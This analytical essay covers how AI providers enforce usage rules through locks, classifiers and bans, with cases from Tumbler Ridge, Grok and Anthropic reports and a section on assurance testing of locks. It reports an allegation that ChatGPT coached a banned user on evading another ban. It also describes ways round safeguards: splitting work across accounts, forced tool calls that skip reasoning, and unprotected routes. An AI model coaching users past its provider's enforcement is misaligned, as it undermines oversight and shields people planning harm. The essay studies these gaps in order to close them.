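Demand for keys is strong enough that some criminals now specialise in them. A Russian-speaking group that used to target hotel-booking companies attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days. It wanted access to an unreleased Claude model and never got it, but it stole working keys from at least one company.

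A reseller relay passes many people's requests through accounts it controls, so dozens of customers may look like one to the provider. In one case, a relay account served more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. The dating-app studio also relied on resellers to get and replace accounts.

When a relay sells many people access through one account, both detection and punishment become less accurate. Suppose a relay account has 50 users and one of them is planning fraud. If all 50 are equally active, only 2% of the account's traffic comes from the fraudster. A ban also cuts off the other 49, although they may be breaking the provider's rules on resale or location. The fraudster can buy access from another relay the same day.

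Resellers sometimes deceive their own customers too. One group sold cheap access to a different model under the name "Claude". Its software also stole the customers' genuine Claude credentials, which the group sold to other resellers.

Anthropic can ask people to verify their identity when it sees signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail to do so. This should make banned users take longer to return, because a new email address is no longer enough. But it won't keep everyone out. The group that attacked the AI companies also ran an automated system that created verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces, and it stockpiled them for later. Identity checks will probably deter amateurs more than organised criminals, and they don't stop someone from using a stolen key whose real owner has already been verified.

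### How detection and return combine

A simple calculation shows when these delays matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not an estimate for any provider. Let d be the average number of days until the provider detects a violator, and h the number of days of access that the harm requires. If the chance of detection is the same every day, then:

chance of h uninterrupted days of access = exp(−h/d)

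With an average detection time of 14 days, the results are:

| Days of access the harm requires | Chance of finishing before detection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 93% |
| 7 | 61% |
| 30 | 12% |
| 60 | 1.4% |

Bans that come after two weeks on average do almost nothing to prevent a harm that takes a day, but seem very effective against one that takes two months.

That result assumes that a banned person stays away. Now suppose the person returns after a gap of g days and carries on from where they stopped. Over h days of access, the provider will ban them about h/d times, and each ban costs them g days. So:

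total time ≈ h(1 + g/d)

If a person needs 60 days of access to cause the harm, detection takes 21 days on average, and each ban interrupts access for three days, the person can expect about 2.9 bans and will finish after about 69 days instead of 60.

The expected time is very different if each ban destroys the work. The person then needs 60 uninterrupted days, which takes an average of (d + g)(exp(h/d) − 1), or about 394 days. The Yemen and Mali cases suggest that software projects are closer to the first calculation, because the user keeps the files. A break-in may be closer to the second if the provider warns the victim, since the intruders may then lose everything they had gained.

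The gap also affects how much a provider gains from faster detection. These are the total times for the same 60-day harm when the work survives:

| Average time to detection | Return after 3 days | Return after 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| 21 days | 69 days | 146 days |
| 7 days | 86 days | 317 days |

If people can return in three days, detecting them three times faster adds only 17 days to the time the harm takes. If an identity check keeps them out for a month each time, the same improvement adds 171 days. Recognising people who return also helps. If the average detection time falls from 21 days to three after the first ban, and people still return in three days, the harm takes about 103 days.

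Real detection won't follow these formulas exactly. The chance of detection probably rises as a long project leaves more evidence, which would make bans more effective against slow harms than the first table shows. An operator with many accounts, like the one in Bangladesh, may have no gap in access if the provider finds the accounts one at a time.

The largest error may come from violators the provider never detects, because an average detection time based only on people it caught leaves them out. Suppose 30% of violators are never detected and the rest are detected after an average of 14 days. The chance of a violator completing a harm that takes 60 days is then about 31%, compared with 1.4% if the 14-day average applied to everyone.

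### Tumbler Ridge

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in the town of Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, Canada, and then died by suicide. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025.

In a letter to Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, OpenAI said that an automated system had detected the account and passed it to human reviewers, who had to decide whether the user had broken the usage policy and whether to tell the police. They banned the account but didn't report it, because they "did not identify credible and imminent planning". According to Global News, OpenAI gave the information to the police only after the shooting.

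In the terms used so far, the detection worked and the ban was correct. But the ban removed access to only one account, and the attacker already had another or soon got one. Engadget's *OpenAI will notify authorities of credible threats* confirms the second account. *OpenAI Bows to Canadian Pressure Over Tumbler Ridge Shooting Failures* (2026), a short news summary, adds that OpenAI discovered it only after the police had released the attacker's name. If that is right, the company's systems hadn't connected the second account with the banned one.

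In September, the US magazine Mother Jones made a more serious allegation. According to MobileSyrup's *Report details disturbing ways ChatGPT aided the Tumbler Ridge shooter* (2026), the magazine's investigation said that ChatGPT itself gave the attacker tips for avoiding another ban. The Canadian Press' *Report on Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations shocks B.C. attorney general* (2026) points out that the magazine doesn't describe its sources, so outsiders can't easily check the claim. *How ChatGPT Advised the Tumbler Ridge Shooter* (Follman, 2026) quotes the chatbot as advising the attacker to "be clever about it". If the quotations are accurate, the model was undermining the enforcement of its own provider's rules.

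OpenAI has since changed when it contacts the police. According to Global News, OpenAI wrote in its letter that it had made the threshold "more flexible" several months earlier. It sent the letter within three weeks of the shooting, so this change must have come before the attack, but it didn't lead OpenAI to report the account it had already banned. The Logic, a Canadian business news site, quotes OpenAI as saying that if it discovered the same account today, it would refer it to the police. OpenAI also promised to report credible threats even when the user names no target or time, to set up direct contacts with Canadian police, and to get better at detecting people who return after a ban.

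Solomon asked OpenAI to look again at messages it had flagged in the past year, which was sensible because the threshold had changed. The Logic reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told him the reassessment was already under way. Solomon also asked experts at the Canadian AI Safety Institute to assess the new rules, which would provide an outside check.

The experts in BetaKit's *OpenAI connection to Tumbler Ridge tragedy* urge caution about reporting more users to the police because of the risk to privacy. This is a strong objection because real attackers are so rare. If a provider banned 10,000 accounts a year for violent content and five of their owners would go on to attack someone, reporting everyone would give the police the names of 9,995 people who would not. Some would be writing fiction or describing their fears, and a visit from armed police is much worse than a lost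 account. Reporting only imminent planning would avoid most of these mistakes, but it would also miss an attacker who is still months away from acting.

It isn't clear that a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting, or that the attacker needed ChatGPT to carry it out. Several lawsuits against OpenAI over the case may produce the missing evidence, including when the second account opened and what OpenAI's systems recorded about it.

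## Which harms each method can address

Economists studied a similar choice long before there were AI providers. To reduce deaths in hotel fires, a government can make hotels install sprinklers, or it can let victims sue after a fire. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, compares the two approaches. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, published the final version in 1984. He identifies four things that should decide between them:

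- whether the authorities or the people doing something risky know more about the risk
- whether the people responsible could pay for all the harm
- whether they might escape being sued
- how much each approach costs to run.

*Economic Analysis of the General Structure of the Law* (Shavell, 2003) also sorts laws by when they take effect. In its examples, a fence around a reservoir stops people from polluting it, a fine for having no sprinklers punishes an act whether or not there is a fire, and a lawsuit follows harm. A configuration lock is like the fence. A ban usually follows a prohibited request, before or after any harm occurs. Like the fence, it then blocks further requests until the person finds a way back in.

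### What carries over from accident law

Shavell argues that the less the state knows about how dangerous an act is, the later it should intervene. If it can't tell which gun owners will threaten somebody, it may do better to punish threats than to forbid carrying guns. AI providers are in much the same position with most requests for emails or computer code.

Locks work better than bans when the provider knows more than the customer about a risk. The homework firm may not realise that an AI agent could leak its pupils' data by fetching made-up web addresses. If so, threatening to ban the firm would do little to prevent a leak. Anthropic lets its hosted agents fetch only addresses that have already appeared in the session, which protects the firm anyway.

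For bans, the equivalent of ability to pay damages is the value of the account the customer would lose. Suppose a fraud would earn $500 and has an 80% chance of leading to a ban. A firm that would lose $10,000 of business with its account has an expected loss of $8,000, so the threat of a ban should deter it. Someone with a throwaway account worth $20 has an expected loss of $16, far less than the fraud would earn.

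People who can't pay for the harm they cause have too little reason to avoid it, which Shavell (2008) calls the judgment-proof problem in *Liability for Accidents*. One remedy he lists is to require a minimum level of assets before someone may engage in a risky activity. Identity checks have a similar effect on AI users because they make an account harder to replace.

Another remedy is to punish the act without waiting for the harm. In Shavell's example, a person would gain $50 from an act with a 10% chance of causing $1,000 of harm. A lawsuit after the harm deters only people with at least $500 to lose, because 10% of $500 is $50. A penalty that is sure to follow the act itself deters anyone with at least $50 to lose. This supports banning people for serious attempts, even unsuccessful ones.

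Wrongdoers who escape punishment are a bigger problem for bans than for lawsuits. If only one wrongdoer in four ever has to pay, a court can restore the deterrent by ordering that one to pay four times the harm they caused. A provider can't increase the penalty in the same way, because it can close an account only once.

Locks usually cost less to administer than bans. A fence around a reservoir is cheaper than guards, and checking a setting is cheaper than monitoring everyone's requests. But Shavell also counts the benefits people get from the activity, and locks can greatly reduce those benefits by blocking legitimate use. Customers bear that loss, so it may not show up in a provider's enforcement budget.

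The analogy is limited because Shavell asks what would be best for society, whereas a provider is a business that may care more about its revenue or reputation. His conclusion about combining the two approaches is still useful. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) concludes that using both is generally better than using either alone, because regulators make mistakes when they know too little, and liability falls short when people escape it or can't pay.

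### Four questions to ask of a harm

These considerations suggest four questions for a provider:

1. Does the harm need a setting that software can see?
2. Is the harm done before detection is likely?
3. Can the provider identify the actor and keep them out?
4. Would a lock also remove much legitimate use?

A lock suits a harm that requires a setting the provider can see and few honest customers use. Bans are better suited to harms that develop slowly and are caused by people who can't easily return after being banned. The table applies the questions to eight harms. The answers are rough judgements based mainly on the cases in the earlier sections, and a new product or a better identity check could change them.

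| Harm | Needs a visible setting? | Done before likely detection? | Can the provider keep the actor out? | Legitimate use a lock would remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model copying | Yes for hidden reasoning, no for ordinary answers | Partly, since copiers keep what they collect | With difficulty | Some |
| Sexualised images of real people | Partly: often a photo to edit | Yes, within seconds | Sometimes | Much, if it stops all photo editing |
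| Voice imitation | Yes: a recording of the voice | Yes, within minutes | With difficulty | Some, but less with consent checks |
| Scams | No | Often | With difficulty | Most business writing |
| Influence operations | No | Usually not | For a while | Most political and commercial writing |
| Network intrusion | No | Often, within hours | With difficulty, especially if they steal keys | Much security work |
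| Surveillance software | No | Usually not, but the software survives a ban | Sometimes | Much ordinary programming |
| Biological research | Rarely | Usually not for a whole project | Sometimes | Much medical research |

A configuration lock suits voice imitation best, but even there OpenAI had to add a classifier. Bans probably work best against influence operations, because these operations need weeks or months to build an audience.

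Scams and network intrusion are the most worrying harms in the table. They need no special API setting, they can be over quickly, and the people responsible are good at getting new accounts. A provider therefore has to rely heavily on warnings to victims, the model's refusals, and classifiers that act while the model is answering.

### Grok, January 2026

One company tried several of these methods on the same harm within two weeks. Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network X. Around the end of 2025, large numbers of X users began asking it to alter photos of real people, mostly women, to show them in bikinis or lingerie. The targets included private individuals and public figures, according to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI.

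The German broadcaster DW reports that AI Forensics, a non-profit in Paris, analyzed more than 20,000 images that Grok generated and found that more than half of the images of people showed them in minimal clothing. About 2% seemed to show minors.

X began by warning users in early January that prompting Grok to make illegal content would carry the same consequences as uploading it, including permanent suspension. The rule was reasonable but would have been very hard to enforce. Over 24 hours on 5 and 6 January, after the warning, the independent researcher Genevieve Oh counted about 6,700 sexually suggestive or "undressed" images an hour from Grok's account on X.

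That is about 160,000 images a day. At ten minutes per image, reviewing them all would take around 3,350 people working eight-hour days. X could have automated much of the review, but the image would usually have been public before anyone suspended the user, so the suspension would have done little for the victim.

Next, X limited who could use the feature. From about 9 January, free users who tagged Grok in a post to ask for an image got an automated message instead. Charging for access provides some protection because a payment card makes a person easier to identify, but a subscriber can still make the same image. X had also left other ways to use the feature. *Elon Musk's X Partially Restricts Grok's Image Editing Amid Deepfake Controversy* (2026) reports that Grok's editing tools remained available to all X users, including for sexually explicit images.

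CCDH, the campaign group that had tested OpenAI's reporting system, later estimated the total at about 3 million sexualised images in roughly the 11 days before the limit, or about 270,000 a day. It extrapolated from a sample of 20,000 images, and the total depends on what it counted as sexualised. Oh's count was lower but of the same order of magnitude.

On 14 January X announced a technical block to stop Grok's account from editing images of real people in "revealing clothing such as bikinis", even for subscribers. This followed the narrower limit of the week before, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). X also kept image creation through Grok's account limited to paying users, which it called an "extra layer of protection", according to Channels TV's *Musk's Grok Barred From Undressing Images After Global Backlash* (2026). X said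 it would block users from generating any pictures of real people in underwear or similar clothing in places where such images are illegal.

Users still faced the threat of sanctions. ForkLog's *xAI Restricts Explicit Image Generation on X via Grok* (2026) says the same statement covered reports to law enforcement and action against users who broke X's rules.

The block didn't work properly at first. The Washington Times (2026) said that multiple reports contradicted the announcement, and TechSpot (2026) mentioned reports that the restriction was easy to bypass. Techyes (2026) described a test in which reporters used a free account in the separate Grok app that evening and still got images of a person in a bikini. Musk blamed user requests and occasional "adversarial hacking of Grok prompts". The free-account test suggests that the rules for Grok's account on X didn't cover the app, which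 would be a simpler explanation for at least part of the problem.

Reuters then ran a larger test with photos of its own reporters. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 prompts (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January. The samples were small and the reporters chose the prompts, so these rates don't show how often ordinary attempts succeeded.

X called all of these limits "technological measures", but they worked in different ways. The limits based on subscription status and location were locks, because software can check both. Deciding whether a picture shows a real person in revealing clothing requires a judgement about content, so that limit needed a classifier or a refusal by the model. X could have used a stricter lock by switching off all photo editing until the classifier worked. Many people would have lost a harmless tool for a few weeks, but that seems justified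 when a feature is producing thousands of sexualised images an hour.

### The EU's ban on "nudification" apps

An EU ban on AI nudification apps took effect on 2 December, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). Jarovsky (2026) quotes the provisions in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, a newsletter on AI law. They forbid marketing, putting into service or using an AI system that generates or manipulates realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexually explicit activities without that person's consent. The consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit". Another provision covers child sexual abuse material, with no exception for consent.

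Companies can face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. In Shavell's terms, these fines partly solve the judgment-proof problem, because a large provider that controls the tool has something to lose even if an anonymous user does not.

According to Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, providers can't place a system on the EU market without adequate technical safeguards against creating such material, "including safe prompt design or abuse detection". The law doesn't make them choose one method. Safe prompt design is meant to prevent the image from being created. Abuse detection could mean a classifier that blocks the image, or monitoring that leads to a ban. The Grok episode suggests that the difference matters a great deal, since detecting an image after publication does little for the person in it.

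A lock can't check consent for sexual images, just as it can't for voice recordings. The simplest way to comply is to refuse all sexual images of identifiable people. This would also stop consenting adults from making pictures of themselves, but that is a small loss compared with most of the others in the table. Recognising an identifiable person is the harder technical problem, because a user can describe someone in words without uploading anything.

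Providers may soon know more about what counts as adequate. Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026) reports that the Commission is taking comments on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027. The ban is a few days old, so there is no useful evidence yet about how well it works.

### When good and bad work look the same

Biology is harder because the same request can serve different purposes. Work that helps scientists recognise a dangerous virus may also help someone make one. Anthropic describes several of these dual-use cases in its September report and, as with the chikungunya work, doesn't claim that the scientists meant harm.

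A researcher in a country where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude was studying how highly pathogenic bird flu adapts to mammals. These viruses have killed roughly half of the people with confirmed infections but don't spread efficiently between humans. The research could help experts spot a natural pandemic strain early, but it also involved plans to introduce mutations associated with adaptation to mammals and airborne spread.

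The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic's classifiers blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Haiku 4.5, two of its weakest. Anthropic describes the help as primarily clerical, but it included study design, which most scientists would consider more than clerical. A stronger model would probably have helped more.

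In another case, a user of a reseller relay had Claude Opus 5 write a complete grant application for research on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox and mpox. The work took about an hour and covered the central hypothesis, experimental design and statistical plans. The proposal was to find viral genes that disable part of the immune system and confirm that deleting one makes the virus weaker in mice. Somebody who wanted a stronger virus could use the same knowledge. Anthropic's classifiers didn't block the request, partly because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

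This case also complicates the table. A biological project takes months or years, but the part that needs the model may take an hour. A ban can come long before the research ends and still be too late to stop Claude from helping with that part.

In two further cases, researchers worked on venoms and toxins. One built a collection of venom molecules and a system for designing new ones. The goal was to develop painkillers and other medicines, but the collection also included starting points for paralysing agents. The other used a computer to redesign several toxins and told Claude to keep the identities of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in progress reports.

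The classifiers allowed most of this work, as Anthropic intended. It designed them to keep novices away from known weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and a classifier that blocked all new toxin research would also block work on new medicines.

Anthropic banned both toxin researchers for using Claude from unsupported regions, which was much easier to establish than their intent. The bans therefore don't show whether Anthropic could have enforced its rules on biology. A researcher doing identical work in a supported country might still have an account.

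Anthropic concludes that trusted-user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". In these programmes, the provider vets people before giving them access to the sensitive abilities. Access then depends mainly on who is asking rather than on what the request contains, much as OpenAI's early review judged customers' plans before their applications went live. Anthropic also wants to retain data so that it can notice suspicious activity by trusted users.

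Vetting is a sensible answer to the dual-use problem, but an example in Anthropic's own report is a good argument against relying on it too much. Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, employed thousands of scientists, most of whom thought they were doing basic or defensive research. Those scientists would have passed an interview about their intentions by answering truthfully.

Checking institutions as well as individuals would help with that problem, but it can also block harmless research. When Anthropic examined 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science, so excluding everyone at those institutions would stop far more harmless work than dangerous work. Criminals also try to reach restricted models through trusted-access programmes, so the provider has to keep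 checking people after it admits them.

The five biology cases support the claim that classifiers aren't enough, but none of them tests whether trusted-user programmes are safe.

### Work in harmless-looking parts

Some projects look dangerous only as a whole. In another case from Anthropic's September report, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find goods with both civilian and military uses. The work consisted of price requests, tender documents and supplier searches, which are routine at ordinary companies. But the manager also used Claude to write a director briefings that openly described avoiding European trade controls. Anyone who read the briefings alongside the price requests could see that the purchasing work was meant to get around those controls.

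Other users spread the parts across accounts or sessions. An Iranian operator building tools to spy on people inside the country used free Claude accounts in 16 organisations, each with a single user. The weapons cell in Yemen divided its work among many sessions so that no session would reveal the whole plan.

A made-up calculation shows why the wider view matters. Suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to a weapons project, and a certain kind of harmless-looking request is twice as common in such projects as elsewhere. One such request raises the chance that the account belongs to a weapons project from 0.01% to 0.02%, which is still too low to act on. But if 15 different clues of the same strength appear together, each doubles the odds, and the chance rises to about 77%.

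If the user divides the 15 clues equally among five accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.08%. The provider loses almost all the information the clues gave it, unless it can tell that the accounts belong to the same user.

This overstates the power of weak clues because real clues overlap. Somebody who asks about rocket motors is likely to ask about fins too, whether they build missiles or enter student competitions, so the second question adds less evidence than the first. Even so, investigators can find a pattern spread over months that locks and ordinary classifiers miss, if they have the records and can link the accounts.

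A provider could respond by lowering the threshold at which its classifier flags each part. That would catch more of these projects, but it would also inconvenience people who write tender documents or flight simulators professionally.

### Moving to another model

When a provider blocks someone, they may take the work elsewhere. Criminologists call this displacement, and it can follow a lock, a classifier or a ban.

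Zhipu's researchers moved from Fable to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because, according to Anthropic, they thought those models had weaker safeguards. The bird flu researcher stayed with Anthropic but used its less capable models. The virology platform used more permissive competitors for requests that Claude would refuse.

Some users don't need a provider. The surveillance system in Mali runs on local models, so it has no account for a company to close. A Chinese researcher who used Claude to build software for attacking air defences also ran another model on an internal network. A ban may have slowed this researcher down, but it can't have removed AI from the project.

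Enforcement can reduce harm even when it displaces projects to other models, because those models may be less useful. Suppose a provider stops 100 equally harmful projects, of which 30 give up and 70 move to other models. If the new models are just as useful, enforcement has prevented only 30% of the harm. If the projects that move do half as much harm on the new models, it has prevented 65%. In both cases the provider sees all 100 projects disappear from its own service, so it can't tell from its own figures how much harm it prevented.

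Moving can also take time and money, and every safeguard at another provider makes it harder, so it helps when companies share their findings. Anthropic says it shared its findings on the dating-app studio with other AI companies because the studio used their models too. Reuters reporters who tested Grok also tried chatbots from OpenAI, Google and Meta, which refused to make the images. Someone who left Grok after a successful block would have had to look harder for a replacement, although specialised "nudification" apps already existed.

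How much a restriction on the strongest models hinders misuse depends on the harm. Someone writing fake political posts loses little by switching to a weaker model, since almost any recent one can write them fluently. A team that needs help with difficult virology may lose a lot. Such restrictions are therefore more useful against the rare harms that require the strongest models' abilities than against the common harms that weaker models can also assist.

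### A customer that can ban the provider

Enforcement also works differently when the customer is a government. In early 2026, the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) was using Claude on classified networks. Anthropic's contract terms prohibited its use for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons.

In January, defence secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused to drop its two exceptions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that the company could not "in good conscience accede" to the request. Sean Parnell, the department's spokesman, said the department had no interest in either use but would not let any company "dictate the terms regarding how we make operational decisions".

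The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant to keep untrustworthy suppliers out of military systems. Anthropic challenged this in court. Normally the provider is the one threatening to cut off a customer that won't accept its rules.

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department that night. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, it named the same two prohibited uses and added a third, high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit systems. The contract allowed the department to use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", but OpenAI said its deployment method gave better protection than contract terms alone. It would provide the models through a "cloud-only deployment", run its own safety systems on them, and keep OpenAI staff with security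 clearances involved.

OpenAI's approach has an advantage in preventing one of these harms, autonomous weapons. A drone that loses its connection can't use a model in a distant data centre, so keeping the model off the drone makes some autonomous weapons impossible to build with it. This works like a lock and doesn't depend on the department's promises. It gives weaker protection against a weapon that stays connected, or a system that chooses targets in the cloud and sends them to the weapon.

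Cloud deployment does much less to prevent mass surveillance, which mostly consists of analysing large amounts of text and data in a data centre. An analyst who searches foreign messages and one who searches Americans' messages may use the same settings. OpenAI would have to tell them apart with classifiers or its cleared staff, and outsiders can't check how well either works on a classified system. Within days, after public criticism, OpenAI and the department added explicit contract language against intentional domestic surveillance of Americans. This suggests that OpenAI also thought architecture alone was not enough.

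Anthropic's contractual limits could cover uses that no setting reveals, including surveillance. But they depend on the customer's compliance, and the provider's last resort is to withdraw. OpenAI has the same last resort, since it said it could terminate its agreement if the government broke the terms. To do so, it would first have to discover a secret violation and then cut off the military, perhaps during a war. The dispute over Anthropic's terms shows how the government might respond and how quickly another provider can take over the work.

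## What a lock proves in an assurance case

Checking that a model runs only in the cloud is easier than checking what an analyst is using it for. Locks have the same advantage in an assurance case, because a provider can support a claim about settings without knowing why anyone is using the model. But the claim is of little use until the provider connects those settings to what the model does.

### Assumptions and guarantees

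Engineers who build a system from many parts often write a contract for each part. In the standard definition, a contract consists of a set of variables, assumptions about the part's surroundings, and guarantees about the part's behaviour. *Correct-by-Construction Design of Contextual Robotic Missions Using Contracts* (2023) applies this definition to robots.

*Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that issues refunds. The contract guarantees that the agent will stay within the authorised limit, on the assumption that another service supplies valid authorisation information. If that service supplies the wrong limit, the agent can pay out far too much without breaching its contract.

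Parts fit together when the guarantee of one is the assumption of another. Suppose a provider has tested how often its model helps with cyberattacks. With reasoning on, the model helped with 2% of the harmful requests in the test, and with reasoning off, it helped with 12%. (These numbers are invented, but Anthropic found a difference in the same direction with Claude Opus 4.6.) The provider then locks reasoning on, which gives it two contracts:

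| | Assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The model reasons before it answers | It helps with about 2% of harmful requests like those in the test |
| Lock | Every request reaches the model through the API's check | Reasoning is on in every request the provider serves |

Without the lock, the 2% figure describes only customers who choose to leave reasoning on. With it, the provider can apply the figure to everyone. As a rule over all served requests, the lock's guarantee is:

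for every request r served to the model: reasoning(r) = on

The word "every" matters. If 1% of harmful requests ran with reasoning off, the average rate of help would rise only from 2% to 2.1%. But a person who knew how to turn reasoning off could do it every time and get help with 12% of their harmful requests.

This rule also has a hole in it. OpenRouter explains that on Claude models that always reason, forcing a tool call makes the model skip its reasoning and squeeze its working into the tool's input. A request could therefore satisfy the rule as written and still get an answer without reasoning. Anthropic has refused forced tool calls since Fable 5.1, and the provider in the example would need the same condition:

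for every request r served to the model: reasoning(r) = on, and forced_tool(r) = no

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) uses the term "fidelity" for the property that failed here, that a system's records remain a valid description of the world. The paper proposes a system in which an AI agent must supply a machine-checkable proof before each action, and fidelity is one condition of that system's safety. Its example is a payment that is within budget according to the records, although the service may have charged extra fees. A setting that reads "on" while the model isn't reasoning is the same kind of mistake.

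### Documentation and tests

Documentation is the weakest evidence for a lock because it describes what the provider intends. It is still useful because it gives outsiders specific claims to test. Anthropic's page on preserved thinking, for example, lists the models and platforms it covers and the error a customer should expect.

A good tester checks a lock by sending the API two requests that are identical except for the forbidden setting. The API should refuse only the request with that setting. If both fail, the key may have expired or the service may be down, so the refusal is no evidence about the lock.

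The tester should also read the response, not just its status code. A tester who looks only for errors would think that Anthropic's account restriction on reasoning records had failed, because the API drops records from unlinked accounts without returning an error. A tester could also wrongly conclude that a different lock had worked, if the API accepted a forbidden setting, ignored it on one endpoint and obeyed it on another.

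Anyone with an account can run these tests, so they're usually the best evidence available to people outside the company.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Suppose a tester draws n forbidden requests at random, and the API refuses them all. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

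(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded up slightly. The approximation is good once n is more than about 30.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | about 10% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |
| 30,000 | about 0.01% |

If the lock passes all 3,000 tests, the tester can be fairly confident that it fails on fewer than one forbidden request in 1,000. A lock with a higher failure rate would pass every test less than 5% of the time.

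The tests have to differ in the ways that matter. An API that refuses a request once will normally refuse an exact copy, so sending one request 3,000 times is not much better than sending it once.

More seriously, the bound applies only to requests sampled the way the tester sampled them. Suppose the lock works everywhere except on one forgotten route, which carries one in 5,000 ordinary requests. If the tester samples routes in proportion to ordinary traffic, 3,000 tests have about a 55% chance of missing it. The bound would still be correct, since the overall failure rate is 0.02%, which is under 0.1%. But someone looking for the unprotected route doesn't choose at random, and once they find it, they can send all their requests through it and the lock will fail on 100% of them.

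Random testing would need about 15,000 requests to have a 95% chance of hitting that route at least once. If the tester sends every request to the main endpoint, the tests will never reach it.

A tester with a complete list of routes could find it with one pair of requests per route. Anthropic's public list of where preserved thinking applies has eight hosting arrangements, some with two APIs, and three to seven models on each. If every listed API serves every listed model, there are 66 combinations. Older and newer accounts have different rules on some of these models, so testing both kinds of account on every combination would take 132 pairs of requests, which a computer could send in minutes.

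### The inventory

A full inventory of the routes to the model therefore strengthens an assurance case more than thousands of extra tests on routes the provider already knows about. It is also harder to produce, because it must include even the routes that no customer is supposed to use. A public list like Anthropic's only shows customers where a feature should work.

Complete mediation requires every request to pass through the check. One sensible way to look for exceptions is to start from the computers that run the model and work backwards to every program that can send them a request. The search should include staff tools, test systems and partners' clouds as well as the documented endpoints.

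The assurance case should also list changes made after the check. Anthropic warns customers that a fallback, which passes a refused request to another model, can switch models without an instruction from the customer's code. If an API looks up the rules for the model named in a request and a different model then answers, the API may have applied the wrong rules. Nothing suggests this has happened with Anthropic's locks, but such a path is easy to overlook.

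Even a mathematical proof needs this step. Ciliberto and colleagues prove that their constraints hold for every agent, including a malicious one, but the proof assumes that the checkpoint is the agent's only way to act on whatever the contract protects, or that any other way has been accounted for. They suggest establishing this by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no other connection to the outside. A provider can do something similar by configuring the model's computers to accept connections only from the program that performs the check. The inventory then contains one route instead of 66, at least for the computers the provider controls.

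### Production logs

Tests cover only the requests that somebody thought of, so the provider also searches its logs of requests that customers sent. For the example rule, it looks for any served request that had reasoning off or a forced tool call. If there are none among ten billion requests, the lock has held for all the recorded traffic.

The main weakness is that a forgotten route may not write to the log either. The provider can look for missing traffic by comparing the log with a separate count, such as its bills or the number of answers the model produced. If the model produced 10 billion answers and the log contains 9.98 billion, the provider has to explain the other 20 million.

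The log should record the settings that the model received, after any alterations, because they may differ from those in the customer's original request. It doesn't need the content of the conversation, so a provider could in principle keep this evidence even for customers with zero data retention, whose prompts it can't store, if their agreements allow it.

A clean log also can't show whether the lock would have held if somebody had tried harder to get past it. A log with 40,000 refusals and no successes shows that the lock has at least been tested, although most of those attempts probably came from customers with outdated software.

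### Code review and proof

A reviewer who reads the code can find exceptions that no tester would guess, such as a line that skips the check for a particular customer. Automated tools are worse at this. A lock usually fails because of a logic bug, a fault in which software breaks the unwritten rules about how it should behave. According to Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026), such bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. When a lock fails, nothing crashes and the customer gets an answer. Anthropic tried four ways of finding logic bugs with language models, and the simplest worked best, so this kind of review may become cheaper.

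Human reviewers make mistakes, and the program in use may not be the one they read. A machine-checked proof addresses the reviewers' mistakes. It also addresses the possible mismatch between programs if it covers the compiled program, which is the version the computer runs.

Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes the largest recent example. Working with a company called Theorem, Anthropic had Claude prove security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work started from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. The proofs cover every input up to a certain size, rather than just a sample.

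EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that Claude proved, for each of 239 test programs, that any input under 64 megabytes leads to a normal exit, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion. (An assertion is a line of code that stops the program if a stated condition is false.) The proofs apply to a mathematical model of a program that does one thing at a time on a RISC-V processor, under Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They don't rule out other kinds of bug.

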